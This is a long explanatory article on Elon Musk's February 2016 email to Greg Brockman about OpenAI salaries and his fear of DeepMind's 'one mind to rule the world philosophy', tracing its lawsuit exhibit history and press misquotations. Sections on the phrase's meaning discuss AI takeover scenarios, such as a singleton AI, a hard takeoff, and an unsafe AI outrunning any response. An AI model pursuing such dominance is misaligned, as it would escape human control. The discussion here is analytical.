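# Elon Musk's 2016 email "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress"

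## What Musk wrote, to whom and when

Elon Musk wrote "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" in a short email about pay, with the subject line "compensation framework". He sent it to Greg Brockman at 12:09 a.m. on 22 February 2016 and copied Sam Altman. All three were founders of OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory then ten weeks old. Right after the line about stress, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind, a rival laboratory in London, won. He gave its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" as the reason. The email stayed private until November 2024, when Musk's lawyers filed it in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

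Accounts differ slightly on who received the email. The lawyers Marc Toberoff and Jaymie Parkkinen wrote in their *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) that Musk emailed "Altman and Brockman" in late February. The header shows that the email was addressed to Brockman and copied to Altman. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024) also names Brockman as the recipient. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that reprints company emails from public records, gives the date as 22 February 2016. The addressee matters mainly because Musk was answering a question from Brockman.

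### The people and the two laboratories

In early 2016 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a small staff and large pledges from donors. Its founders had announced it on 11 December 2015. Fortune (2015) reported that day that donors had put up $1 billion, that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years, and that Musk and Altman were co-chairs. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, then ran Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, had come from Google.

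The question about salaries went to Musk because he was funding OpenAI. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint*, his lawyers say that he supplied most of OpenAI's money in its first several years and that he gave more than $44 million in cash in total. Musk gave a lower figure, $38 million, when he testified at the 2026 trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

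Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build an AI that could be useful for almost anything. Musk was an early investor. Google bought the company in January 2014, and Hassabis remained chief executive until August 2026, when he became chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). He and Musk were still writing to each other in the weeks before the February 2016 email. Internal Tech Emails reprints a note of 2 January 2016 in which Hassabis congratulates Musk on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and warns that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders were praising in interviews, would not solve the safety problem and might make the danger worse. Musk forwarded the note to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman.

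Both laboratories were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) explains it as AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and adds that people often define the term vaguely. Musk does not use the term in the February 2016 email, but AGI is the only plausible goal he could have meant when he wrote "win".

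### The compensation thread

Brockman had written at 11:34 a.m. on Sunday 21 February. He explained that OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, that the consequences would last a long time, and that he did not yet feel comfortable deciding alone. His email, Musk's answer and Brockman's short reply make up the compensation thread.

He began with what OpenAI was paying. Members of the founding team had a salary of $275,000 plus 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. New recruits were to get a salary of $175,000 and a yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take in cash or in stock of Y Combinator or SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to give, so it used those of its founders' companies. The bonus depended on a performance review and could range from nothing to well over $125,000. Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and use the bonus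 to reward the strongest people.

Brockman conceded that the stock was hard to value exactly. He assumed that a recruit would wait eight years before being able to sell it, and he discounted its future value by 20% for each year. Eight cuts of 20% leave about 17 cents of every dollar, so $125,000 of stock in 2016 would correspond to roughly $745,000 at the end of the wait, which is presumably how Brockman arrived at his "$750k".

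OpenAI had first offered the founding team $175,000 each, but it had already raised that once. The day after the launch, amid rumors that DeepMind was preparing counteroffers, it added $100,000 to everyone's salary and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. Brockman compared these salaries with what he knew of pay elsewhere. Two of the people on his list, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, had already joined OpenAI.

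| Employer | Person | Pay, as Brockman reported it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | John Schulman | $250,000 a year in all; Schulman thought he could get $300,000 |
| Facebook AI Research | Wojciech Zaremba | about $1.25 million a year, a spoken offer only |
| Facebook | Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year, much of it in stock |
| Google | Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year |
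| Apple | unnamed candidates | $550,000 in cash, and presumably stock |

DeepMind's offer is the lowest on the list, a fifth of what Facebook had floated to Zaremba and less than OpenAI was now paying its founding team. One offer to one researcher is weak evidence of what DeepMind paid overall, but it was the evidence Musk had, and it suggested that Facebook, Google and Apple were the expensive competitors. Brockman mentions DeepMind only once more, to say that Alex Graves, one of the two scientists outside OpenAI he rated highest, was loyal to it.

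The other was Goodfellow, who worked at Google Brain, a research group then separate from DeepMind. He had invented generative adversarial networks, a method in which two neural networks train against each other until one of them produces convincing images. OpenAI was going to interview him that Wednesday, and Brockman was sure it would then make him an offer on the founding team's terms. Goodfellow had said money was not his main concern, though he wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman expected Google to fight for him. Tulloch was very close to saying yes but worried about the pay cut. A new recruit at OpenAI would get $300,000 including the full bonus, less than half of what Facebook paid him.

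Brockman wanted to know whether to stand firm if Tulloch tried to negotiate, and whether the offer to Goodfellow was final or could change with Google's. If OpenAI would give way in either case, he was no longer sure that a flat scale made sense, and he wondered about signing bonuses instead. At the end he asked about interns, who got $9,000 a month at OpenAI and about $11,000 at Google.

### Musk's reply

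Musk answered half a day later, without going through the questions one by one, and largely abandoned the flat pay scale. He wrote that OpenAI has to do what it takes to get the top talent and should go higher, but he named no figure. Better terms for newcomers would make the existing staff look underpaid, and Musk wrote that it would be fine to revisit their pay at some point if needed.

In the fourth sentence, Musk writes that either OpenAI gets the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind". DeepMind had offered the least of all the employers on Brockman's list, so Musk's worry about it came from something other than the salaries. In the fifth sentence he again gives permission to spend, this time without any limit, saying that whatever it takes to hire "ace talent" is fine by him.

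The next two sentences are the ones usually quoted. In the first, Musk says that DeepMind is causing him extreme mental stress, but he does not say why. In the second, he gives a partial reason. He assumes there is a race and says that it would be bad for DeepMind to "win" because of its philosophy. He does not explain that philosophy or say whether its "one mind" is a machine or a person, and he offers no evidence that people at DeepMind thought this way. He was writing to two colleagues after midnight, and they had presumably heard him on the subject before.

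The Decoder ends its quotation there, and so do Musk's own lawyers in the *Verified First Amended Complaint*. The email has one more sentence, in which Musk writes that DeepMind is obviously making major progress, "and well they should, given the talent level over there". This grudging compliment to DeepMind's staff leads back to Brockman's question, since if DeepMind is strong because of the people it employs, OpenAI needs people as good and has to pay for them. Musk wrote the lines about stress and world rule while arguing for a bigger hiring budget, which gave him some reason to make the threat sound large, though the stress may still have been sincere.

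Brockman replied twelve minutes later, at 12:21. "Read you loud and clear," he wrote. He said he would work out the specifics with Altman and asked Musk to let him know if he wanted to stay in the loop. He did not respond to the remarks about DeepMind's philosophy.

### The "major progress"

Musk does not say which progress he meant, but it was most likely AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Go has far too many lines of play for a computer to search them all, and earlier programs had only reached amateur level. AlphaGo used two neural networks to limit its search to promising lines. One learned which moves were worth considering, first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. The other learned to predict which side was likely to win from a given position.

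In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the win on 27 January 2016, when it published the method in the journal *Nature*, less than four weeks before Musk's email. The match that made the program famous, a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, began on 9 March, more than two weeks after the email, so Musk was not reacting to that. He could have known about the *Nature* paper and the win over Fan Hui, as well as anything he had heard privately, but he never names AlphaGo, so its connection to the email remains a good guess.

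### The email of 19 February

Three days earlier, at 12:05 AM on 19 February, Musk had emailed Sutskever, copying Brockman and Altman. OpenAI (2024) later published the email, partly redacted, in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. In two to three years it might not get past 50%, but it would likely get past 10%. He did not define "a deep mind", but the natural reading is AGI or something close to it.

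On those figures, Musk gave DeepMind a real chance of winning by 2018 or 2019, but quite possibly less than an even one, so he did not think it was about to win. He dreaded that outcome enough for even those odds to explain the stress. But he followed the estimate with a rule of thumb, that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Someone who follows that rule will deliberately estimate a rival's chances on the high side, and his line three days later about getting "whipped" should be read with the same caution.

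In his email of 19 February, Musk also made the hiring argument more calmly. He agreed that OpenAI should not rush to hire weak people. He wanted it to redouble its search for the best ones, work urgently, and produce something significant within six to nine months so that talented researchers elsewhere would notice.

Sutskever replied the same morning. Musk had been surprised that the field was taking so long to work out how machines could form concepts, which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever answered that concepts were one problem among several. Machines also had to learn from unlabelled data, apply what they learned on one task to another, and keep learning as long as they were in use, and they still handled language poorly. He wrote that nobody could build AI yet because key ideas were missing, and that powerful ideas come from top people. He thought huge computing clusters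 were worth having but mattered less. He was confident that OpenAI's existing staff could produce a respectable result in six to nine months, but much less confident that they could produce one that would change the field. Brockman's question about what to pay top people reached Musk two days later.

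## How the email became public and how it was misquoted

Musk's lawyers made the February 2016 email public on 14 November 2024, as an exhibit in his federal lawsuit. OpenAI has twice published old emails from Musk on its website in response to his lawsuits, but neither post includes this one.

### The first lawsuit and OpenAI's first post

Musk first sued OpenAI and Altman on 29 February 2024, in a California state court in San Francisco. He accused them of breaking OpenAI's founding agreement by putting profit first. He had left OpenAI's board six years earlier and had since started a competitor, xAI.

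OpenAI replied on 5 March with a blog post that cited four emails (OpenAI, 2024). In one, from late 2015, Musk urged the founders to announce $1 billion in funding, because the $100 million that Altman and Brockman planned to raise would sound "hopeless". In another, from February 2018, he called Tesla the only path that could hope to rival Google. In December 2018 he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year "immediately or forget it". In the remaining exchange, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reported the next day that OpenAI was using Musk's words to show that he had supported a for-profit and insisted on raising billions. Musk's 2016 email, about salaries at a ten-week-old nonprofit, would have added little to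 that argument.

Musk dropped the state case one day before hearings were due to start, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, and sued again in federal court a few months later. The new case, Musk v. Altman, began on 5 August 2024 before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in the Northern District of California.

### Exhibit 7

In November, Musk's lawyers filed an expanded version of his complaint, the document that sets out a plaintiff's case. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* contains 26 claims in 107 pages, from breach of contract to racketeering. Marc Toberoff filed a declaration with it and attached a numbered set of documents. The February 2016 email is Exhibit 7. Exhibit 1 is Altman's May 2015 email proposing an AI project to Musk, and Exhibit 13 records a quarrel among the founders in September 2017.

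The lawyers quote it in a passage on Musk's "crucial contributions" to show that he brought the money that gave OpenAI "a fighting chance", but they leave out Brockman's question about pay. The omission matters because three paragraphs earlier they write that "Google/DeepMind" tried to squelch the new laboratory with "lavish compensation packages". The compensation thread supports this for Google, but for DeepMind it contains only a rumor of counteroffers and one actual offer, the lowest on Brockman's list.

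The email gives even less support to the lawsuit's central claim, that Altman and Brockman promised Musk an open nonprofit and then betrayed him. It is good evidence that Musk was willing to spend money, but not of the terms on which he did so, because he does not mention any such promise in it.

The lawyers' quotations are not always exact, either. In September 2017 Musk told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The complaint quotes him as saying that otherwise he is providing "free funding to a start-up". Both the text that OpenAI later published and the trial exhibit, as The Verge reproduces it, have "free funding for you to create a startup". The meaning is nearly the same, but the complaint's version omits the accusation against the people he was writing to.

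The Decoder, an AI news site, quoted the lines about stress and ruling the world from the exhibits on 17 November, three days after the filing. OpenAI's second post came almost four weeks later, so the press cannot have taken the email from there.

### OpenAI's second post

On 13 December 2024 OpenAI published a much longer collection of emails and text messages. It was meant to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit OpenAI, and that he had his wealth manager register a company for it in September 2017. OpenAI called Musk's latest filing his fourth attempt in less than a year to reframe his claims. The post includes Musk's email of 19 February 2016, in which he estimated DeepMind's chances of creating "a deep mind", but not the email he sent three days later.

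OpenAI did not say why it left out the email of 22 February, but the arrangement of the post suggests that OpenAI may have had no use for it. The post puts the email of 19 February under a heading about early 2017, when OpenAI says it realized that it would need billions of dollars for computing power. Musk had written that DeepMind's chances did not sound crazy "given their resources", which fits OpenAI's argument that it needed more money. OpenAI also printed Sutskever's reply that big computing clusters matter less than ideas, which weakens that argument. The email of 22 February is about salaries. It had already been public for a month, and it shows Musk as the generous backer of a nonprofit, which was his lawyers' point.

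OpenAI also redacted parts of what it published. In December 2018 Musk wrote to the other founders that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI removed. The Verge later reported that the name in the trial exhibit is "Demis", meaning Hassabis. But OpenAI left the same name in a September 2017 letter, in which Brockman and Sutskever tell Musk that he is afraid of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's December post would have learned about Musk's fear of Hassabis mainly from what other people wrote.

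Both sides published parts of that September 2017 thread, for opposite purposes. Musk's lawyers quoted his angry reply, which told the others to either leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit, as proof that he had defended the nonprofit. That excerpt is misleading without the letter he was replying to, which OpenAI published. In it, Brockman and Sutskever objected that his terms could give him absolute control of AGI. According to OpenAI, he had spent the previous six weeks negotiating to set up a for-profit with himself in charge.

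The easiest place to read all this correspondence is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Its compiler combined the court emails with those from OpenAI's two posts to make a readable copy of everything. This may have helped to obscure where the February 2016 email came from, because a reader who first sees it there could easily think OpenAI released it.

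### The trial and the verdict

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. The following month Gonzalez Rogers threw out some of Musk's claims, including false advertising, but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims go forward. Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Musk was claiming $150 billion in damages and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and return OpenAI fully to nonprofit status. Earlier that month he had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charity. The judge split the trial into liability and remedies phases. The jury's verdict on liability would be advisory, leaving the final decision to her.

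The trial exhibits had new numbers. The September 2017 letter, for example, became Exhibit 158. The Verge kept a running list of the exhibits, and the February 2016 email is not among those released up to 1 May. The jury may still have seen it, because lawyers introduced more documents after that date and witnesses, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were still testifying on 11 May.

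The list does include another email chain about the same problem, starting in February 2016. Altman told Musk that OpenAI would need more money than he had budgeted, because of "the salaries in the field" and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to contribute $20 million a year for three years. This chain was better evidence than the February 2016 email for a lawyer who wanted to show that Musk had funded OpenAI's hiring, because it included a figure.

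On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives, deciding that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations. That decision depended on when Musk learned, or should have learned, what OpenAI was doing. The 2016 email was too early to help either side on this question, and the relevant documents are from later years. For instance, Altman sent Musk the terms of a planned for-profit in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI.

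Gonzalez Rogers had also kept existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future, out of the trial. That left little room to argue about "one mind to rule the world". Because the jury decided the case on timing, its verdict doesn't show whether Musk's or OpenAI's account of how the laboratory began is more accurate.

### How Musk was credited with another person's sentence

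The best-known misquotation started with an accurate article. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, a roundup in an AI newsletter, puts the lines about stress and world rule under a heading about how much Musk dislikes DeepMind. The next sentence correctly names Brockman and Sutskever as the source for a second quotation, that Musk was "concerned that Demis [Hassabis] could create an AGI dictatorship". It comes from their letter of 20 September 2017, in which they were describing Musk's own concern to him. But the two quotations are next to each other, and the passage dates only the first.

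A writer at Tom's Hardware then used the roundup as a source. *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes the February 2016 email and immediately afterwards claims that Musk "further aired concerns" about Hassabis and an AGI dictatorship. This attributes Brockman and Sutskever's sentence to Musk, though the article keeps the square brackets that Transformer put around "Hassabis". The headline dates the phrase to 2016, nineteen months too early, and changes "AGI" to "AI" inside the quotation marks.

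Musk probably did have this fear. Brockman and Sutskever had worked with him for almost two years and were writing to him directly, and he did not dispute the point when he answered that afternoon. But the merged quotation misrepresents the 2016 email, in which Musk never says whose "one mind" would rule the world. With the later sentence attached, he appears to explain that he meant Hassabis, and readers have no reason to suspect that other people wrote the explanation in another year.

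The merged version also hides why Brockman and Sutskever brought up Musk's fear of a dictator, which was to argue that he should not have the power to become one. Tom's Hardware does report their objection further down, but as a worry that Musk might become a dictator "in the company". They were worried about who would control AGI, a far larger matter than control of the company.

At least one social media account copied the headline and the merged paragraph word for word. PC Gamer's 2026 article *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* avoids the mistake. It keeps the two documents separate and credits the dictatorship sentence to Sutskever, who sent the letter, though Brockman also signed it. The article has two smaller faults. It says that Musk and others put the "one mind" philosophy "squarely on Hassabis' shoulders", but Musk names only the company in the February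 2016 email. It also says that the September 2017 letter got no answer, but Musk replied angrily, ignoring the argument about dictators.

PC Gamer also covers the rest of the email better than the earlier reports did. It says that Musk was writing about hiring, and it prints his closing compliment to DeepMind's staff. Transformer and Tom's Hardware leave out both.

Without the question about salaries, the lines about stress and ruling the world can read as an explanation of why OpenAI existed. Tom's Hardware uses them roughly this way and adds that DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for founding OpenAI. The Decoder quotes them directly after saying that fear of Google and DeepMind had driven Musk "from the outset". Both claims may be right, but they need evidence from 2015, because by February 2016 OpenAI already existed and Musk was telling Brockman how much to spend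 on staff.

Because the last sentence is missing, readers see DeepMind only as a threat and don't learn that Musk attributed its progress to talent.

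## What "one mind to rule the world" could mean

Musk did not explain the phrase in the compensation thread, and Brockman did not ask him to. Musk may have meant a single AI so far ahead of all others that nothing could stop it, or a person or company that would rule through such an AI. The distinction matters because the two dangers have different remedies. Several AIs of similar strength might keep any one of them from dominating, whoever built them. Stopping a person or company from ruling through AI requires limiting the power of the people who run a laboratory, which applied to Musk and OpenAI as much as to DeepMind.

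### A single dominant AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be an AI, a world government or a dictator, so the term covers both things Musk may have meant. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good. It would have no rivals, so it could end wars and arms races, but nobody could remove it if it had the wrong goals. In 2014, Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses the idea at length.

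An AI could become a singleton by improving very quickly. In what researchers call a hard takeoff, an AI reaches human level and then improves itself far beyond that within weeks. A laboratory only three months ahead would then have an overwhelmingly powerful system before its nearest competitor had anything comparable. If the same progress took decades, competitors would have time to catch up, and the world would be more likely to end up with several similarly powerful AIs.

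The word "mind" is weak evidence that Musk was thinking of a machine. In his email of 19 February, he had written about "DeepMind creating a deep mind", where the mind can only be an AI. But he was also playing on the company's name, and he may have been doing so again when he wrote "one mind to rule the world" three days later.

The alternative that OpenAI's founders wanted is more informative. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that they create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". He called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. Musk replied, "Agree on all". On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman an opening for the announcement in which he proposed spreading AI as widely as possible "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that the power of digital intelligence would not be "overly concentrated".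 He seems to have imagined many AIs, each doing what some person wanted.

About an hour later, Altman sent back a shorter version that kept the idea of AI as an extension of human wills but said AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few". Musk had described concentrated power without saying who or what would hold it, while in Altman's version people would hold it. Nothing suggests that either of them saw this as a substantive change.

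Brockman explained the reasoning on 21 March 2016, four weeks after Musk's email. *Wired* had interviewed him and its fact-checker had follow-up questions, so he sent Musk two draft answers for approval. In one he wrote that extending individual wills was the most promising way to keep AI beneficial, because "many agents with about the same capabilities" could "keep any one bad actor in check". He added that he wouldn't claim OpenAI had all the answers. Musk replied, "Sounds good".

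Brockman's argument depends on the AIs being "about the same". After a hard takeoff, the leading AI would have no equals, and many weaker ones might not restrain it. He also leaves open whether the bad actor is an AI or a person using one. His answer would work against either, which is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's founders distinguished between the two fears in early 2016.

### A person or company in control

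Musk's clearest statement from that spring is about people and companies controlling AI. On 27 April 2016 he drafted a reply to *The New York Times*, which had asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Musk's fears of AI were "hysterical". He wrote that the power of AI should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". He does not mention DeepMind in the draft, but he wrote it nine weeks after the February 2016 email.

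The letter of 20 September 2017 from Sutskever and Brockman does name Hassabis, in the sentence about an AGI dictatorship that Tom's Hardware later credited to Musk. At the time, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit OpenAI. Musk had written a week earlier that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. He wanted to appoint four directors to a board that might grow to sixteen, giving him a quarter of the votes. According to OpenAI, he also demanded a majority of the shares and to be chief executive.

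Brockman and Sutskever had already raised the problem through Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. In her notes of 28 August, she listed one of their demands as non-negotiable, an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called the notes "very annoying" and asked her to encourage the two men to start a company.

In September they wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when they could design it to prevent this.

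They acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he told them he hated the job. They took this as a sign that he would keep his control when the time came to give it up. They also disagreed with his claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because a company on track to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it.

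Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that they could leave or keep OpenAI a nonprofit. He did not argue that his control was temporary or point out that he had offered to accept a quarter of the votes. Within the hour he added that the terms they had been discussing were no longer on offer.

Although Brockman and Sutskever were trying to persuade Musk, they had good reason to start from something he believed, so their letter is strong evidence that he feared a human dictator by 2017. It is weaker evidence of what he meant nineteen months earlier, but his worry about Hassabis personally seems to have lasted for years. In December 2018 he wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. AIChief reports that Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk had been "fixated" on Hassabis in OpenAI's early years. The most likely meaning of the 2016 phrase is therefore that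 DeepMind would build one dominant AI and Hassabis or Google would direct it.

### What DeepMind wanted

No known document shows anyone at DeepMind saying that one mind should rule the world. According to Neuron Makers' *Ambition*, DeepMind's founding mission was "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". This slogan does not require a single all-powerful AI, though a suspicious listener might infer one from its scope. It also does not specify who would decide what to solve.

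Hassabis held a view that Musk could have turned into his phrase. According to passages from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, reprinted in *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis agreed with those who saw a "singleton" as the most likely way to make AI safe. He pictured a small group of top scientists living in seclusion and working only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project and to the space station of Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero with whom Hassabis identified.

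Mallaby uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does. Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed him, describes the scenario as one safety-minded laboratory developing AGI on behalf of all humanity. The plan is attractive because a single team has nobody to race against. It concerns who builds AGI, whereas Bostrom's term concerns who rules. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a team that alone possessed superintelligence would have enormous power. Its promise to act for humanity would not settle who was in charge, which is the objection Brockman and Sutskever later made to Musk.

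OpenAI's founders had a similar idea at first. Altman had suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in May 2015. Under the June plan that Musk accepted, a foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious how to do that, a group of five would decide, and Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires.

Musk may have heard about Hassabis's plan in person. In 2015 he attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, where DeepMind described its plans. Mallaby writes that Hassabis later felt Musk had used what he heard there to double-cross him. If Hassabis talked about a single team at that meeting, "one mind to rule the world" could be Musk's hostile summary of that idea.

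But Musk was not a careful witness about Hassabis. He had tried to buy DeepMind in 2014 and lost to Google, and Mallaby thinks Musk was still bitter a year later. *Book review* recounts that he also denounced Hassabis as an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. PC Gamer confirms that Hassabis's studio made the game. Players run a villain's secret base and try to take over the world, but making such a game is weak evidence of Hassabis's politics.

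Hassabis's dealings with Google are better evidence, and they suggest he did not want one person or company to have the last word. When Google bought DeepMind, he wanted an independent board, rather than a profit-driven corporate one, to have the final say on releasing its AI. Mallaby described what followed to the writer Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. The safety board's first meeting was a disaster because Musk chaired it and set up OpenAI as a competitor. DeepMind and Google then negotiated secretly for three years over a replacement, under the name Project Mario, but failed because Google would not give outsiders a say over its technology.

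An independent board would also have given DeepMind more freedom from Google, so Hassabis had a reason beyond safety to want one, though it would have limited him too. Without one, Google kept the final say, which is close to the control by "any one company" that Musk warned about in April 2016. According to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis's other safeguard was a pledge he had extracted that DeepMind's AI would never serve military purposes, but Google now sells it to armed forces, including those of the United States.

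More recently Hassabis has argued for control from outside the companies. Mallaby told Mounk that Hassabis has long advocated a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, to set international AI policy that governments would enforce. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA, Wall Street's private watchdog, as reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception, and formal rules could follow once the tests had proved effective. Hassabis hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

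That proposal assumes many competing laboratories under a common supervisor. But Hassabis made it ten years after Musk's email, when ChatGPT had already ended any hope of a single laboratory building AGI alone, so the proposal is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2016.

### Hassabis's letter of January 2016

Hassabis does not appear to have replied publicly to the February 2016 email. The best record of his side from that time is the letter he sent Musk on 2 January, seven weeks earlier. Internal Tech Emails reprints it from the trial document, including the names redacted in the 2024 version.

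After congratulating Musk on the Falcon 9, Hassabis wrote that he presumed Musk realized open-sourcing AI was "not some sort of panacea" for safety. He said there were many good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and "may increase the risk to the world". He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked to hear Musk's counterarguments.

Musk forwarded the letter to his colleagues six minutes later, and Sutskever summarized the blog post's argument for them within the hour. If a hard takeoff happens, a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and OpenAI has open-sourced everything, then someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware can build an unsafe AI that will take off before anyone can respond. This scenario is also the main weakness in the answer Brockman later drafted for *Wired*, since no other agents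 would have similar enough ability to keep the unsafe AI in check.

Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He concluded from it that OpenAI should become less open over time, and wrote that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term and possibly the medium term, at least for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, and the email chain contains no answer to Hassabis.

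The letter may have made Musk more suspicious, because someone who objects to giving AI to everyone could want to keep it for himself. But Hassabis said he objected on safety grounds, and Musk had privately agreed that OpenAI might one day have to keep its science secret. In his other draft answer for *Wired*, Brockman likewise wrote that OpenAI would give away its research for now, might later hold back a dangerous technology, and would always give away the benefits. If Mallaby is right that Hassabis also wanted to build AGI for all humanity, the main remaining disagreement was over who would be in charge of it.

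## Was OpenAI founded because of DeepMind?

OpenAI was founded partly because of DeepMind. In 2015 emails, Altman said he wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Musk described the laboratory they were planning as DeepMind's opposite. But they also wrote a good deal about safety and about sharing AI with everyone. The February 2016 email doesn't show how much each reason mattered, because Musk wrote it ten weeks after the launch, and his stress about DeepMind may have begun only once he was competing with it.

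### The claim in the press

Journalists writing about OpenAI in 2026 usually treated rivalry with Google and DeepMind as an established reason for its founding. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) says Google's purchase of DeepMind scared Musk so much that he decided to launch a competitor with Altman. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* attributes the founding "in large part" to a desire to develop AGI before Google and Hassabis. Hayden Field makes the strongest claim in The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head*, writing that "from the start, OpenAI was designed to oppose Google".

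Fortune's version is the easiest to check because it names an event, Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Altman first wrote to Musk about a laboratory sixteen months later. Musk may well still have been frightened by then, but the purchase alone doesn't explain why the two men acted when they did.

Fortune's editor put a version of this theory to Hassabis, who partly agreed. He spoke of "butterfly effects" and gave some of the credit to AlphaGo, saying that OpenAI's founders had watched "that match" and "wanted a piece of that action". But AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol and the news of its earlier win over Fan Hui both came after OpenAI's launch, so the match can't be why the founders started, though it may have spurred them on. Hassabis was there for all of this and still confused the dates ten years later, which is a reason for caution about what Musk and Brockman told the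 court.

### What the founders wrote in 2015

Altman's email of 25 May 2015 is the earliest evidence, and it supports the rivalry account fairly well. He thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good to him for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, and promised to support all regulation "aggressively". Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

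Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google, and he did not mention DeepMind. He may have named Google because it was ahead. In pretrial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Microsoft's Satya Nadella agreed that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015. Anyone starting an ambitious AI laboratory that year would have competed with Google, whatever their reasons.

Altman did not mention any competitor in his longer plan of 24 June. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and the researchers' financial rewards to be unrelated to what they built, so that money would not tempt them to build the wrong thing. But he proposed to create the *first* general AI, which meant building it before Google did.

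Musk and Altman discussed safeguards again in October. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of the trial exhibits, describes Altman proposing a safety board that would hold a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Since a second key can only slow a release, it is an odd thing to want if the only aim is to beat Google.

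The best evidence that Musk was thinking of DeepMind in particular comes from November 2015, before the laboratory had a name. He suggested "Freemind" because it conveyed digital intelligence freely available to everyone, "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He used nearly the same phrase, "one mind to rule the world", in his February 2016 email to Brockman, so his hostility to DeepMind began before he was running a competitor. The later phrase probably also comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the One Ring gives its master power over those who wear the other rings. That fits a person ruling through AI slightly better than an AI ruling by itself.

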